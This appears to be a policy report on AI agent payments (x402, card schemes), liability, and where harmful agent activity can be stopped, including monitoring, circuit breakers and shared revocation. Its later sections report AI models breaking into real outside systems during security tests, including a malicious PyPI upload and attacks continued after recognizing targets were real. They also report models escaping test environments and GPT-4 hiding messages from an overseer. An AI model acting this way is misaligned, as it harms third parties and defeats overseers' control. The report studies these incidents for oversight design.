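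By late 2026, the card schemes were live but appeared small, although none seems to publish how much agents spend. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* lists more than 30 European issuers in Visa's program but names only four merchants. OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout in March and, on November 13, launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Chargeflow reports that the wallet is open only to US adults on ChatGPT's Pro plan and asks them to approve each purchase, for example with a face scan. These approvals provide good evidence of consent, but they prevent the agent from buying anything when its user isn't available to respond.

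### Paying without cards

The x402 protocol is the main open alternative for payments. Coinbase and Cloudflare started it, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. It uses stablecoins, which are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually at one dollar each. An agent that wants a weather forecast could pay for it as follows:

1. The agent requests the forecast, and the server replies with a price.
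2. The agent repeats its request with a signed permission to transfer that amount.
3. A service called a facilitator checks the permission and submits the transfer to a blockchain, paying the blockchain's fee itself.
4. The server sends the forecast.

The agent needs no card and no account with the seller, though its owner still has to get the stablecoins. The protocol also avoids the fixed fee on card payments, which is often about 30 cents. On a five-cent forecast, that fee would be six times the price. Keyrock's research with Coinbase and other companies in the field found that 76% of x402 payments were below 30 cents.

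But x402 also removes the chargeback. If the assistant had bought the camera this way, the researcher would have to recover the $400 from the shop or the thief without a bank's help. EU buyers would keep their right to return goods, but that right is of little use if the seller has disappeared. A buyer can limit the risk by keeping little money in the agent's wallet or, if the seller agrees, by using escrow.

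A stablecoin's issuer can freeze funds, so x402 payments are still subject to some central control. FBT Gibbons explains that most issuers act only on a court order or a request from the authorities, and that consumers have no standard way to ask for a reversal. In August 2022, for example, Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze about $75,000 at addresses linked to Tornado Cash after the US government sanctioned the service. A freeze can stop a thief from spending the researcher's $400, but it doesn't return the money to the researcher.

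Hodge (2026) found in *Who's Actually Paying?* that 99.6% of the value that moved through x402 was in USDC, so Circle could in principle freeze nearly all of it. Unlike a shopping platform, Circle doesn't decide which agents may buy from which sellers, and sellers are free to accept other stablecoins. But an agent that Circle has blocked would currently find few places to spend those other stablecoins.

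### How much agents spend through x402

The number of x402 payments is a poor measure of use because payments are cheap to fake. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments. Someone could fake that many payments for about $356,000 in blockchain fees, which the facilitators would pay.

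To find genuine purchases, Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's funds came from, grouped wallets that appeared to be linked, and checked whether the money ever reached an independent party. About 21% of payments were fictitious, mostly from wallets that paid themselves, and another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. In one group, a single funder sent money to 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one address. That address returned 98% of the money to the funder.

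The other 15% of payments, worth $12.8 million, reached someone outside the payer's group. Only about $188,000 of that demonstrably went to services in the protocol's public catalog. Some of the rest may have paid for private services, and some of the linked groups may belong to companies that hold wallets for real customers. Genuine commerce could therefore be worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million.

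Hodge, who writes for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, tried to separate payments made by agents from those made by ordinary scripts on three blockchains. Of the $52.7 million that had moved since May 2025, $25.6 million remained after Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remainder, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. But Hodge's tests classify an agent as a script if it always pays the same price, so they could miss many agents that use a single service.

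Visa's own report, which uses another method to remove wash trading and tests, puts x402's volume at $15.0 million up to April 2026. These totals differ because they cover different dates and blockchains and define fake activity differently. All are tiny for a payment system, and Clifford Chance reports that x402's volume has fallen considerably from its peak.

### Does liability centralize agent commerce?

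For consumer purchases like a camera, liability favors centralization. A shop that accepts a registered agent with a network token can usually pass fraud losses to the issuer. If it accepts an unknown agent that types in a card number, it normally bears those losses. An independent agent can pay by card either way, but the shop has a good reason to prefer a registered one.

Making the agent's maker liable wouldn't necessarily help independent agents. Meta or OpenAI could promise to cover a thousand bad $400 orders, but a person who runs an agent at home could not. Shops would probably trust the larger company's promise, so a rule that protects consumers could also push small makers out. Participants at the Clifford Chance meeting saw a related problem if regulators can reach only banks and payment companies, because those companies then bear the cost of compliance and have more reason to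 restrict whom they deal with.

Open mandate formats reduce the need for a central registry, because a shop can check what a user signed no matter who made the agent. But a mandate is only evidence, and a shop also wants to know who will cover the loss if a payment is disputed. AP2 leaves dispute resolution out of its specification. It also lets shops rely on lists of trusted agent providers without saying who should keep them, so Visa's or Mastercard's list could become the de facto standard.

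The card networks could change this by making the card issuer liable for any order that carries a valid mandate from its customer. The issuer would then vouch for a customer it already knows, and nobody would have to certify the agent. Visa says its European program already links each payment to a verified user and their explicit instruction, but the program also requires a recognized agent. Issuers might object that a valid mandate doesn't stop a malicious seller from steering the agent to a bad purchase within the customer's limits.

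The card networks will also influence how the open format develops. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Google donated AP2 in April to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. The unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026) lists Mastercard and Visa as chairs of the alliance's payments group. The two companies know more about card fraud than almost anyone, but they have little reason to design a standard that makes their own registries unnecessary.

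Competing insurers could replace some of the networks' protection, and participants at the Clifford Chance meeting discussed requiring insurance or deposits for larger purchases. Suppose an insurer expects to reimburse 2% of an established agent's $400 orders and 6% of an unknown agent's. It would have to charge at least $8 an order for the established agent and $24 for the newcomer. If the shop paid these premiums out of its $40 profit, it would keep $32 and $16 respectively. The newcomer would be at a disadvantage, but the shop could still afford to admit it, and if one insurer refused to cover it, another might agree to.

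Chargeflow points out two obstacles to this. Existing guarantees for shops often cover only fraud, while many disputes over agents' purchases concern the wrong item or price. A dispute also counts toward Visa's limit even if an insurer has reimbursed the shop. Insurance would therefore do much more to open the market to unknown agents if the networks stopped counting disputes that an insurer had paid for.

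Liability matters least for very small payments, because they aren't worth disputing. An agent that gets a bad five-cent forecast can try another seller. Small payments can still add up, since an agent that makes 5,000 five-cent payments an hour spends $250. But anyone can limit their own agent's losses to $20 by putting only $20 in its wallet, without asking a bank or a card network.

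## Where harmful agent activity can be stopped

Putting only $20 in an agent's wallet limits what its owner can lose, but not the harm the agent can do to others. Suppose an agent emails fraudulent invoices to 10,000 businesses, each charging $480 for a listing in a trade catalog that doesn't exist. It sends 500 an hour, and one recipient in a hundred pays, usually after about two weeks. If nobody intervenes, the agent finishes sending in 20 hours and its owner collects $48,000.

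The table lists eight stopping points, which are places where some party can halt an agent's activity. The speeds are rough estimates, measured from when the party learns of the problem.

| Stopping point | Ground for acting | Speed | Smallest thing it can stop | Honest activity it may also stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ownership of the agent | Seconds, if the agent has a stop control | One task | The agent's unfinished work |
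| Model provider | Usage policy | Seconds for an automatic filter, hours for a human review | One request | Other agents on the same account |
| Hosting company | Terms of service, a court order, or liability for illegal content it knows about | Hours to days | One server | Everything else on that server |
| Network provider | Contract or court order | Minutes to days | One address or domain | Other users of that address |
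| Directory | Listing rules | Minutes, or a day where others copy the list | One listing | Honest services under the same listing |
| Credential issuer | Terms of issue | Minutes to a day | One credential | Everything else the owner does with it |
| Payment service | Contract, card rules, sanctions and money-laundering law | Seconds for a payment, days for an account | One payment | Honest sales through the same account |
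| Service acted upon | Its own terms and control of its own systems | Seconds | One message or request | Honest agents that look similar |

Only the owner, the model provider and the hosting company can switch the agent off. The others can keep it from reaching victims or money, but it will keep running. If a directory deleted the catalog company's listing, the agent would still send the invoices, because it already has the addresses.

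Courts and police mostly work through these parties, for example by ordering a bank to freeze an account. This takes longer than a company acting under its own terms, but the company can't ignore an order as it might a complaint.

Model providers do use their power. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and fraud. A provider can act more precisely when it can identify the customer responsible. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents, reports that HubSpot's agents for businesses run only on OpenAI's models. If one HubSpot customer sent the invoices and OpenAI couldn't tell which, OpenAI would have to rely on HubSpot to find the culprit or cut off every HubSpot customer.

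### The invoices under three arrangements

Suppose first that the agent works inside a business platform that supplies its model, its server and the system companies use to send and pay invoices. If the platform notices after two hours, the agent will already have sent 1,000 invoices, which would normally bring in $4,800. The platform can suspend the owner, delete the unread invoices and hold any payments, so perhaps nobody loses anything. But if the platform mistakes an honest catalog publisher for a fraudster, that publisher loses its agent, customer messages and income all at once.

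On an open network, the owner of an agent that invoices people for listings they never ordered might pay one company for the model, rent a server from another and send the invoices by email. The model's provider can suspend the account within minutes, but it sees only the text that passes through the model, and one fraudulent invoice looks much like an honest one. The recipients have better evidence, since they know they never ordered a listing. But an email doesn't show which company's model wrote it, so they will probably complain to their mail provider or bank instead of the model's provider.

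If the hosting company receives a complaint and shuts down the server after two hours, the agent stops, but the 1,000 invoices remain in inboxes that no single company controls. Each mail provider can move its own customers' copies to the spam folder, but copies held by providers that don't act stay in the inbox.

If an agent runs on a downloadable model on its owner's computer, no model provider can suspend the account and no hosting company can shut down the server. The owner's internet provider can cut the connection, but this also disconnects everyone else who shares it. Police can seize the computer if they can find and reach it, but this could take months, and the agent needs only 20 hours.

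| Stopping point | Hosted model inside one platform | Hosted model on an open network | Downloadable model on the owner's hardware, open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Can stop the agent | Can stop the agent | Can stop the agent |
| Model provider | The platform | A separate company | None |
| Hosting company | The platform | A separate company | None |
| Network provider | The platform's provider, which would hit all its users | The hosting company's provider | The owner's internet provider |
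| Directory | The platform | Each directory, for its own list | Each directory, for its own list |
| Credential issuer | The platform | Each issuer, for its own credentials | Each issuer, for its own credentials |
| Payment service | The platform and the banks behind it | The bank that receives the money | The bank that receives the money |
| Service acted upon | The platform, for every recipient | Each mail provider, for its own users | Each mail provider, for its own users |

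Open protocols therefore remove the one company that can block a sender everywhere and recall its messages. Open weights, which let anyone download and run a model, remove the provider that can suspend the model. An agent can use open weights without open protocols, or the reverse. Someone who runs a downloaded model but sends the invoices through a closed platform can still lose the platform account. If they rent a server to run the model, the hosting company can shut that server down.

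Mail providers matter more when no platform is involved, and a few large ones can stop much of the harmful mail. By Berezin's count, Google and Microsoft handled mail for about 39% of popular domains in July 2026. If the recipients used mail providers in the same proportions and only those two companies blocked the sender, about 6,100 of the 10,000 invoices would still arrive.

The bank is useful in all three arrangements because the fraud fails if the money can't reach the person behind it. Since most victims take two weeks to pay, a bank that freezes the account within a few days could save nearly all of the $48,000. When an agent deletes files or harasses people, the bank can't prevent the harm because there is no later payment to block.

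All this applies when the owner is the fraudster. If an attacker has used a malicious message to hijack an honest company's agent, the company has good reason to stop the agent and, if it notices the problem, can do so faster than anyone else.

### What owners can see and stop

Many owners would have trouble noticing harmful activity by their agents. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they examined offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Ten showed a detailed record of their actions and reasoning. For many business agents, public documents didn't make clear whether owners could monitor individual runs.

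Stop controls were more common. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n had none, although they could act without supervision. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all of its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. To stop an agent from sending bad invoices, a company might then also have to halt the one answering its customers, and would probably hesitate.

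The researchers used public information and did not test the controls, so they may have missed undocumented stop buttons or counted some that don't work. Their cutoff was the end of 2025, and some of these products will have changed since.

In the Index, only seven agents published both a stable name and the internet addresses they used. Six agents looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, so a website that wants to block one of them risks blocking people as well.

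### How the incidents of 2026 ended

Even a company with full records and full control can fail to notice a harmful agent. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

The incidents ended in different ways, according to that assessment and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. Stopping may have been luck, since the model usually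 continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. Each time it recognized that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent that tries to quit should be the easiest kind to stop, so a working way to abort would be a simple safeguard.

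Anthropic could have ended any of these runs, but it didn't know it had a reason to. It began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. It didn't find the fourth, from January, until August. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

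These delays don't show how quickly Anthropic would catch a customer's agent, because the tests deliberately ran without the safeguards on its released models. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had time to act. Anthropic later found that its new live monitors reliably caught this behavior. A different monitor, which checks the model's reasoning afterward, missed the PyPI attack because it misclassified everything as simulated based on that reasoning. Anthropic tested these monitors itself. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate the incidents.

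Central records did make a thorough search possible. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no further incidents as serious as the four. If thousands of owners had run downloaded models on their own computers, no company would have had those transcripts to search.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports a separate incident in which Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions during the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute knew of no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. This makes the incident more relevant to agents that shop and make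 bookings, because they need the internet to work and so can't be kept safe by disconnecting them.

### Attackers with downloadable models

When attackers use downloaded models, their targets have to do most of the work of stopping them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. A provider that finds a reseller's account can close it, but has no way to shut off a model that attackers have downloaded.

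Lawfare, which covers law and national security, cites an independent evaluation in which the downloadable model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with leading hosted models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities. That weakness may matter little here, because the agency said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of flaws.

The agency also said that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily. Targets can therefore still stop most of these agents from getting in, at least until attackers have quieter tools. But each organization has to do this for itself, and a small hotel is less likely than a bank to have someone watching its systems.

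### What botnet takedowns could halt

Authorities have long dealt with harmful software that runs on many computers at once. A botnet, for example, is a group of hijacked computers that one attacker controls. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the computers pass commands among themselves, so the network can keep working if it loses some of them (*PeerHunter*, 2017).

In June 2014, the FBI and its foreign partners acted against GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet of 500,000 to one million computers that stole banking passwords. Court orders allowed them to redirect the infected computers to a server the authorities controlled. In July, the US Justice Department reported that nearly all the active infected computers were contacting only that server. But the number of infected computers had fallen by only about 31%, because the owners still had to remove the malware. The US also charged the botnet's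 alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but could not arrest him because he was in Russia.

Hosting and network providers have been effective at stopping more centralized operations. In 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, a US hosting firm used by spammers. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites research by Clayton that found significantly less spam at a British internet provider around that time. But it also cites a finding that most botnet takedowns had little effect after six weeks. A takedown can still be worthwhile if it prevents six weeks of theft, but authorities may have to repeat it.

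Harmful AI agents could be harder to stop than botnets for two reasons. The owners of hijacked computers generally want the malware gone, while someone who runs a harmful agent on purpose will not help to remove it. Cutting off its operator's commands can also leave a botnet idle, but an agent with its own copy of a model can continue a task it already has. Authorities would then need to reach the computer it runs on or block what it does elsewhere.

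### Sanctions on software that nobody controls

Tornado Cash shows what a government can do when nobody can switch a program off. It is a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that pools deposits from many users, which makes it hard to link a withdrawal to the depositor. In 2020, its developers permanently gave up control of the main contracts, so nobody could change or remove them.

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions that prohibited Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, which North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen money. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulating Decentralized Systems* that the number of transactions then fell by about 72% and stayed low. But Tornado Cash's contracts kept working, and the total amount deposited in most of its pools eventually exceeded its level before the sanctions.

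Users cooperated most with the sanctions on Tornado Cash, and parties further from them cooperated less. After a trial court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, some large "builders", which assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks, began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. Two other builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included these transactions, so the software's availability depended on few parties.

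The proposers hardly changed their behavior. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) reports that some consistently avoided blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions, but the two largest, which together proposed about 40% of all blocks, accepted them. Those blocks paid 15–23% less in fees, so profit doesn't explain why the two accepted them. The post suggests that they value resisting censorship for its own sake. A harmful agent that depended on such a network could therefore keep operating even if most companies refused to serve it.

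The sanctions also affected lawful users. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) describes a man who used Tornado Cash to donate anonymously to Ukraine because he feared Russian hackers. Another used it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. Nearly a quarter of the money sent to such services in 2022 was tied to laundering. Blocking the whole tool was much less precise than freezing particular thieves' funds, as stablecoin issuers can.

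Willett wrote that opinion for the federal appeals court that ruled against the Treasury in November 2024. The law let the government block property in which a foreign person or entity had an interest. The judges held that the unchangeable contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them, control them or keep others from using them. The government could still act against people who misused the software, and Congress could change the law.

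The U.S. Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. OFAC (2025), the Treasury office that runs the list, kept one person linked to Tornado Cash on it. Authorities could also prosecute the developers. In August 2025, a US jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but the contracts kept working. The jury could not agree on the charges of money laundering and violating sanctions.

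Few agents would qualify for the protection the court gave Tornado Cash. The law firm BCLP notes that the ruling would not seem to cover networks whose operators keep some control, and an agent's owner can normally change its instructions or turn it off. Published model weights are more like Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts, because their developer can't recall the copies. But a copy does nothing until it runs on someone's computer, and a court can order that person to turn it off if the authorities can find them.

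## Whether decentralization makes agent networks safer or more dangerous

An open network spreads the power to halt agents over many parties. Critics see this as its main danger, while supporters see it as protection against abuse. The case for a central operator has four premises:

1. Serious harm can come from many agents interacting, even if each one works as intended.
2. Someone has to see the traffic between agents to notice this harm.
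3. Someone has to be able to halt it quickly.
4. Only a central party can do both.

### Testing the case for a central operator

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, et al., 2025) sorts the harms in the first premise into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents that share a goal interfere with each other, as when a traveler's work assistant and home assistant each book a flight to Lisbon. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even when a deal would benefit both. In collusion, agents cooperate when they are supposed to compete. Seven conditions can lead to these failures: unequal information, errors that spread through a network, competition that rewards bad behavior, feedback loops, an inability to make credible promises, abilities or goals that appear only in a group, and new openings for attackers.

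Their best real-world example is collusion. Starting in 2017, many German gas stations adopted software that set prices using data on competitors, the weather and past prices. Margins rose by 9% in markets with any competition and by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high. But those stations weren't on an agent network. Their programs only had to observe each other's prices, so an operator controlling messages between them could not have prevented the collusion.

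Much of the other evidence comes from experiments with older models. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions about them. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The break-ins of 2026, by contrast, mostly involved a single model acting alone. The first premise is plausible, but so far there is more support for it from experiments than from real incidents.

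The second premise follows fairly naturally from these examples, because a single rewrite looks harmless and a single gas station's records can't show collusion. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind want monitors to track transactions across a whole market. The alarm thresholds would be secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Their larger worry is that a network of ordinary agents could together become generally intelligent without anyone noticing.

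Even a monitor that sees everything can miss problems. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 hid messages in innocent-looking text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Anthropic had complete records of its models' break-ins but missed some of them for months. A monitor also doesn't need to run the market it watches. German gas stations have to report price changes to a public authority, and economists found the higher margins by studying price data.

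The third premise is about speed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail. In the 2010 flash crash, automated trading made US share prices collapse within minutes. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose circuit breakers. These would first slow down the busiest agents or charge them more, and would pause all nonessential activity in an emergency.

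A circuit breaker can also halt a network by mistake. One that checks every minute and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks would do so about five times a year. If a single breaker covers the whole network, each false alarm stops everyone's bookings. Separate breakers for each part would limit the damage, but they might react too late to a crisis that spreads from one part to another.

The fourth premise is the weakest. US shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, and after the 2010 crash regulators introduced common rules for pausing trading in a stock on all of them. So a coordinated halt requires shared rules and a shared signal, but not a single owner. Regulators could impose those rules because the exchanges are few and licensed. Imposing similar rules on thousands of people who run agents at home would be much harder. Tomašev and colleagues don't fully accept the fourth premise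 either, since they want several independent overseers and concede that centralized oversight of a large system may not be possible.

### Testing the case against one

Opponents of central control argue first that it creates a single point of failure. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026), which proposes central control of hospital agents, lists this among the drawbacks of its proposal. But decentralized systems can also fail all at once. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe how a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube domestically in 2008 and accidentally brought it down worldwide. The internet's routing protocol let any network claim to have a route to YouTube and did not check the claim. Networks have been slow to adopt a version with checks, partly because nobody can order them all to switch.

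Someone could also take over the center. Tomašev and colleagues concede that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could disable the safety controls or use them as weapons. A center that can freeze any agent in seconds is more useful to whoever takes it over than one that can only send warnings. Audits and outside overseers reduce this risk, provided the operator can't choose or dismiss them.

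Centralized networks may also depend on one model, so that all agents share the same flaws. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of developing a dangerous fault in a given year. If a million agents run on one model, there is a 1% chance that all of them fail. If they are split equally among ten models with independent faults, the chance that at least one model fails rises to almost 10%, but each failure affects only 100,000 agents. On average, 10,000 agents a year are affected in both cases. Using several models is still valuable, because a total failure would leave no working agents to fall back on.

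An open protocol doesn't guarantee this diversity. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, because the best models are expensive to build. A closed platform could also offer ten models. This objection is therefore an argument for variety in models, and open protocols help only if they make it easier for small companies to find users for their models.

Privacy is a stronger objection. An operator that sees all traffic between agents can learn what people buy, whom they meet and how much they would pay. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests cryptographic proofs that would let an agent show it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget. But the more such proofs hide, the harder it is for a monitor to detect abuse. If two hotel chains' assistants were fixing prices, for example, their private messages would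 be the best evidence.

The operator may also profit from the harm. If it takes 6% of every booking and hotel agents collude to raise a $100 room to $120, its commission rises from $6 to $7.20. It then earns more overall unless at least one guest in six stops booking. Chan and colleagues point out that social media companies have not given users detailed control over sensational content, and warn that AI companies could be similarly reluctant to let users limit profitable agent behavior. But small providers on an open network have the same incentive, and a regulator can fine one large operator more easily than a thousand small ones.

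### Three hard cases

**A flaw spreads through copied agents.** Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation by Gu and others in which one doctored image took over a network of up to a million agents. Each infected agent passed on the image's instructions in ordinary conversation. If every infected agent infects one more in each round, the image reaches a million agents in 20 rounds. An operator that blocked it everywhere after round 15 would limit the spread to about 33,000 agents.

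Without an operator, each provider would have to recognize the image or trust another provider's warning. But using different models could slow the spread even if nobody noticed the image. If the agents ran on ten equally common models and the image worked on only one, about one recipient in ten would be vulnerable. After 20 rounds, the image would have infected about seven agents. An operator could also cause the problem by sending a faulty update to all million agents at once. The safest arrangement for this case would combine different models with a fast way to block known threats across providers.

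Suppose a lawful group that documents police abuse uses agents to book meeting rooms and collect donations, and the government wants those agents cut off. If they all run on one platform, the government needs only one order. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists a provision under which a minister can ask developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown, and they must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. On an open network, the government would have to pursue the group's host, bank and model provider separately, and some of them might be abroad.

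The same obstacles would protect a group of fraudsters, since a protocol works the same way for lawful and unlawful groups. A large platform may also have lawyers who challenge an order that a small hosting company would obey. Still, decentralization gives a lawful group more chances to continue if one company gives in. This matters most where courts are weak and the group can't count on a judge to restore its access.

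**A dominant provider's own agents misbehave.** In 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. No one knew where the attack had come from until the two investigations connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene.

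If one company had run both sides, it could have matched the evidence faster, but no outsider would have had independent evidence. A provider investigating its own agents has reason to play down what it finds. Separate ownership therefore has the advantage that the victim can defend itself and publish its findings. That advantage shrinks as the provider grows. If a provider's agents bring a shop 70% of its orders, the shop would find it hard to block them, even on an open network. Only a regulator, or many shops acting together, could then put much pressure on the provider.

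### Designs in between

The first case calls for a quick halt, the second for protection from a single order, and the third for evidence from outside the provider. Several designs are meant to provide some of these without putting one company in charge.

| Design | What it must detect | Who runs it | Agents that don't join | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Which agent acted, and for whom | Agent makers, certifiers and perhaps an intermediary that keeps owners' names | Sites can refuse or restrict them | Partly, through signed requests |
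| Incident reporting | Harm that victims or other agents notice | A public or industry body | Others can still report them | Yes for AI in general, with people filing the reports |
| Partly separate markets | Fraud, collusion and price crashes | Market operators, automated monitors and human reviewers | Trading with them could become illegal | No |
| Shared revocation | Conduct serious enough to justify a freeze | Several independent key holders | They keep running wherever nobody checks credentials | Yes for cryptocurrency, but apparently not for agents |

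**Identifiers and attribution.** Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each running copy of an agent, whereas Web Bot Auth's signatures usually identify only a company. The identifier could link an agent to its certificates, its legal owner, and any helper agents it started. An intermediary could keep the owner's name secret unless someone had a legal reason to ask for it. Such links might have let Hugging Face trace its attacker within minutes. But an attacker can omit the identifier or steal one, so it works best for agents whose owners mean no harm.

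A certificate is only as reliable as the company that issues it. Chan and colleagues cite the privacy seals issued by TRUSTe, a company that often did not check the websites it certified. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Dishonest agents have more to gain from a seal than agents that people already trust do, so a careless certifier can attract the least trustworthy customers.

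Chan and colleagues also propose giving agents separate channels into websites. If malicious instructions were spreading among agents, a hotel could close its agent channel and keep taking bookings from people. This would help even if the hotel couldn't identify the compromised agents, though it would shut out the other agents too.

**Incident reporting.** No intermediary can watch an agent that someone runs on their own computer, but the people and agents it deals with can report it. In early 2025, when Chan and colleagues wrote their paper, several civil society groups collected reports of AI incidents, but nothing committed companies or governments to respond. For *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), 23 experts helped work out what a security incident report should contain, such as the agent's memory, the tools it used and how independently it could act. They also warned that reports could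 leak private data and that attackers could target the reporting system. Agents can write convincing false reports in bulk, so a reporting body would need a way to verify who filed each report.

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes digital markets where agents trade with one another, perhaps in their own currency, and gates limit what passes into the human economy. If a gate exchanged at most $1 million a day, a crash in the agent market could drain no more than that through the gate each day. Automated monitors would flag suspicious trades, a second automated system could hold them temporarily, and human experts would decide the hardest cases.

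The separation would suit agents that trade computing time much better than agents that book trips. A Lisbon guesthouse needs euros and has to prepare a real room, so almost every useful booking would have to pass through the gate. Businesses would also be tempted to deal with agents outside the market to avoid its limits. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single party can control how separate the market stays. They consider banning trade with unregistered agents, which would close this loophole, but a government could then cut off the group that documents police abuse by canceling its registration. They recommend small pilots, such as managing a university campus's electricity.

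**Revocation by several parties.** Requiring signatures from *k* of *n* independent key holders can prevent a single company from freezing agents at will. If nine of 12 must sign, an attacker needs nine keys to order a freeze, but any four holders can block one by refusing to sign. The rule can also delay a freeze. If each holder has an 80% chance of being available within an hour, the chance of reaching at least nine in that time is only 79%. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested software for such votes on 1,000 generated events per scenario, and the software rejected forged and duplicate signatures every time. This is a good test of the signature checks, but it doesn't show whether the holders would make good decisions.

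A freeze also has to reach the agent's helpers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, whether or not the agent cooperates. *VERA* (2026) adds an exception for helpers that also work for someone else. If a helper is comparing flights for both the researcher and a colleague, revoking the researcher's permission should leave the colleague's search running. A site that never checks credentials would still serve the researcher's search after the revocation.

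Arbitrum, a payment network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has used a nine-of-12 rule to freeze stolen money. On April 18, 2026, thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a financial service whose link between blockchains relied on a single verifier. Some of the money reached Arbitrum. According to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), Arbitrum's Security Council consulted law enforcement and debated at length before acting. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported the freeze shortly after midnight on April 21, New York time. The council had moved the money without the thieves' key by briefly rewriting one of the network's contracts.

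Arbitrum's Security Council took two days to freeze the stolen funds, which was fast enough to save $71 million but would be far too slow to stop a harmful image that spreads among agents in minutes. Most commenters on Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) supported the freeze, but several objected that the council had no published criteria for using this power. One pointed out that the council could have used the same method to impersonate any address, not just the thieves'.

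The freeze also made the council a target for legal claims. On May 1, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served a notice to stop the money from moving, arguing that North Korean hackers had stolen it. Bankless reports that they mailed copies to council members and large holders of Arbitrum's tokens, who could face personal liability if they disobeyed. The Defiant reports that a judge later allowed a vote on releasing the money without deciding who could ultimately claim it. A court could therefore still control what happened to the money even though 12 people shared control of it, and a government could pressure such a council to freeze a lawful group's agents.

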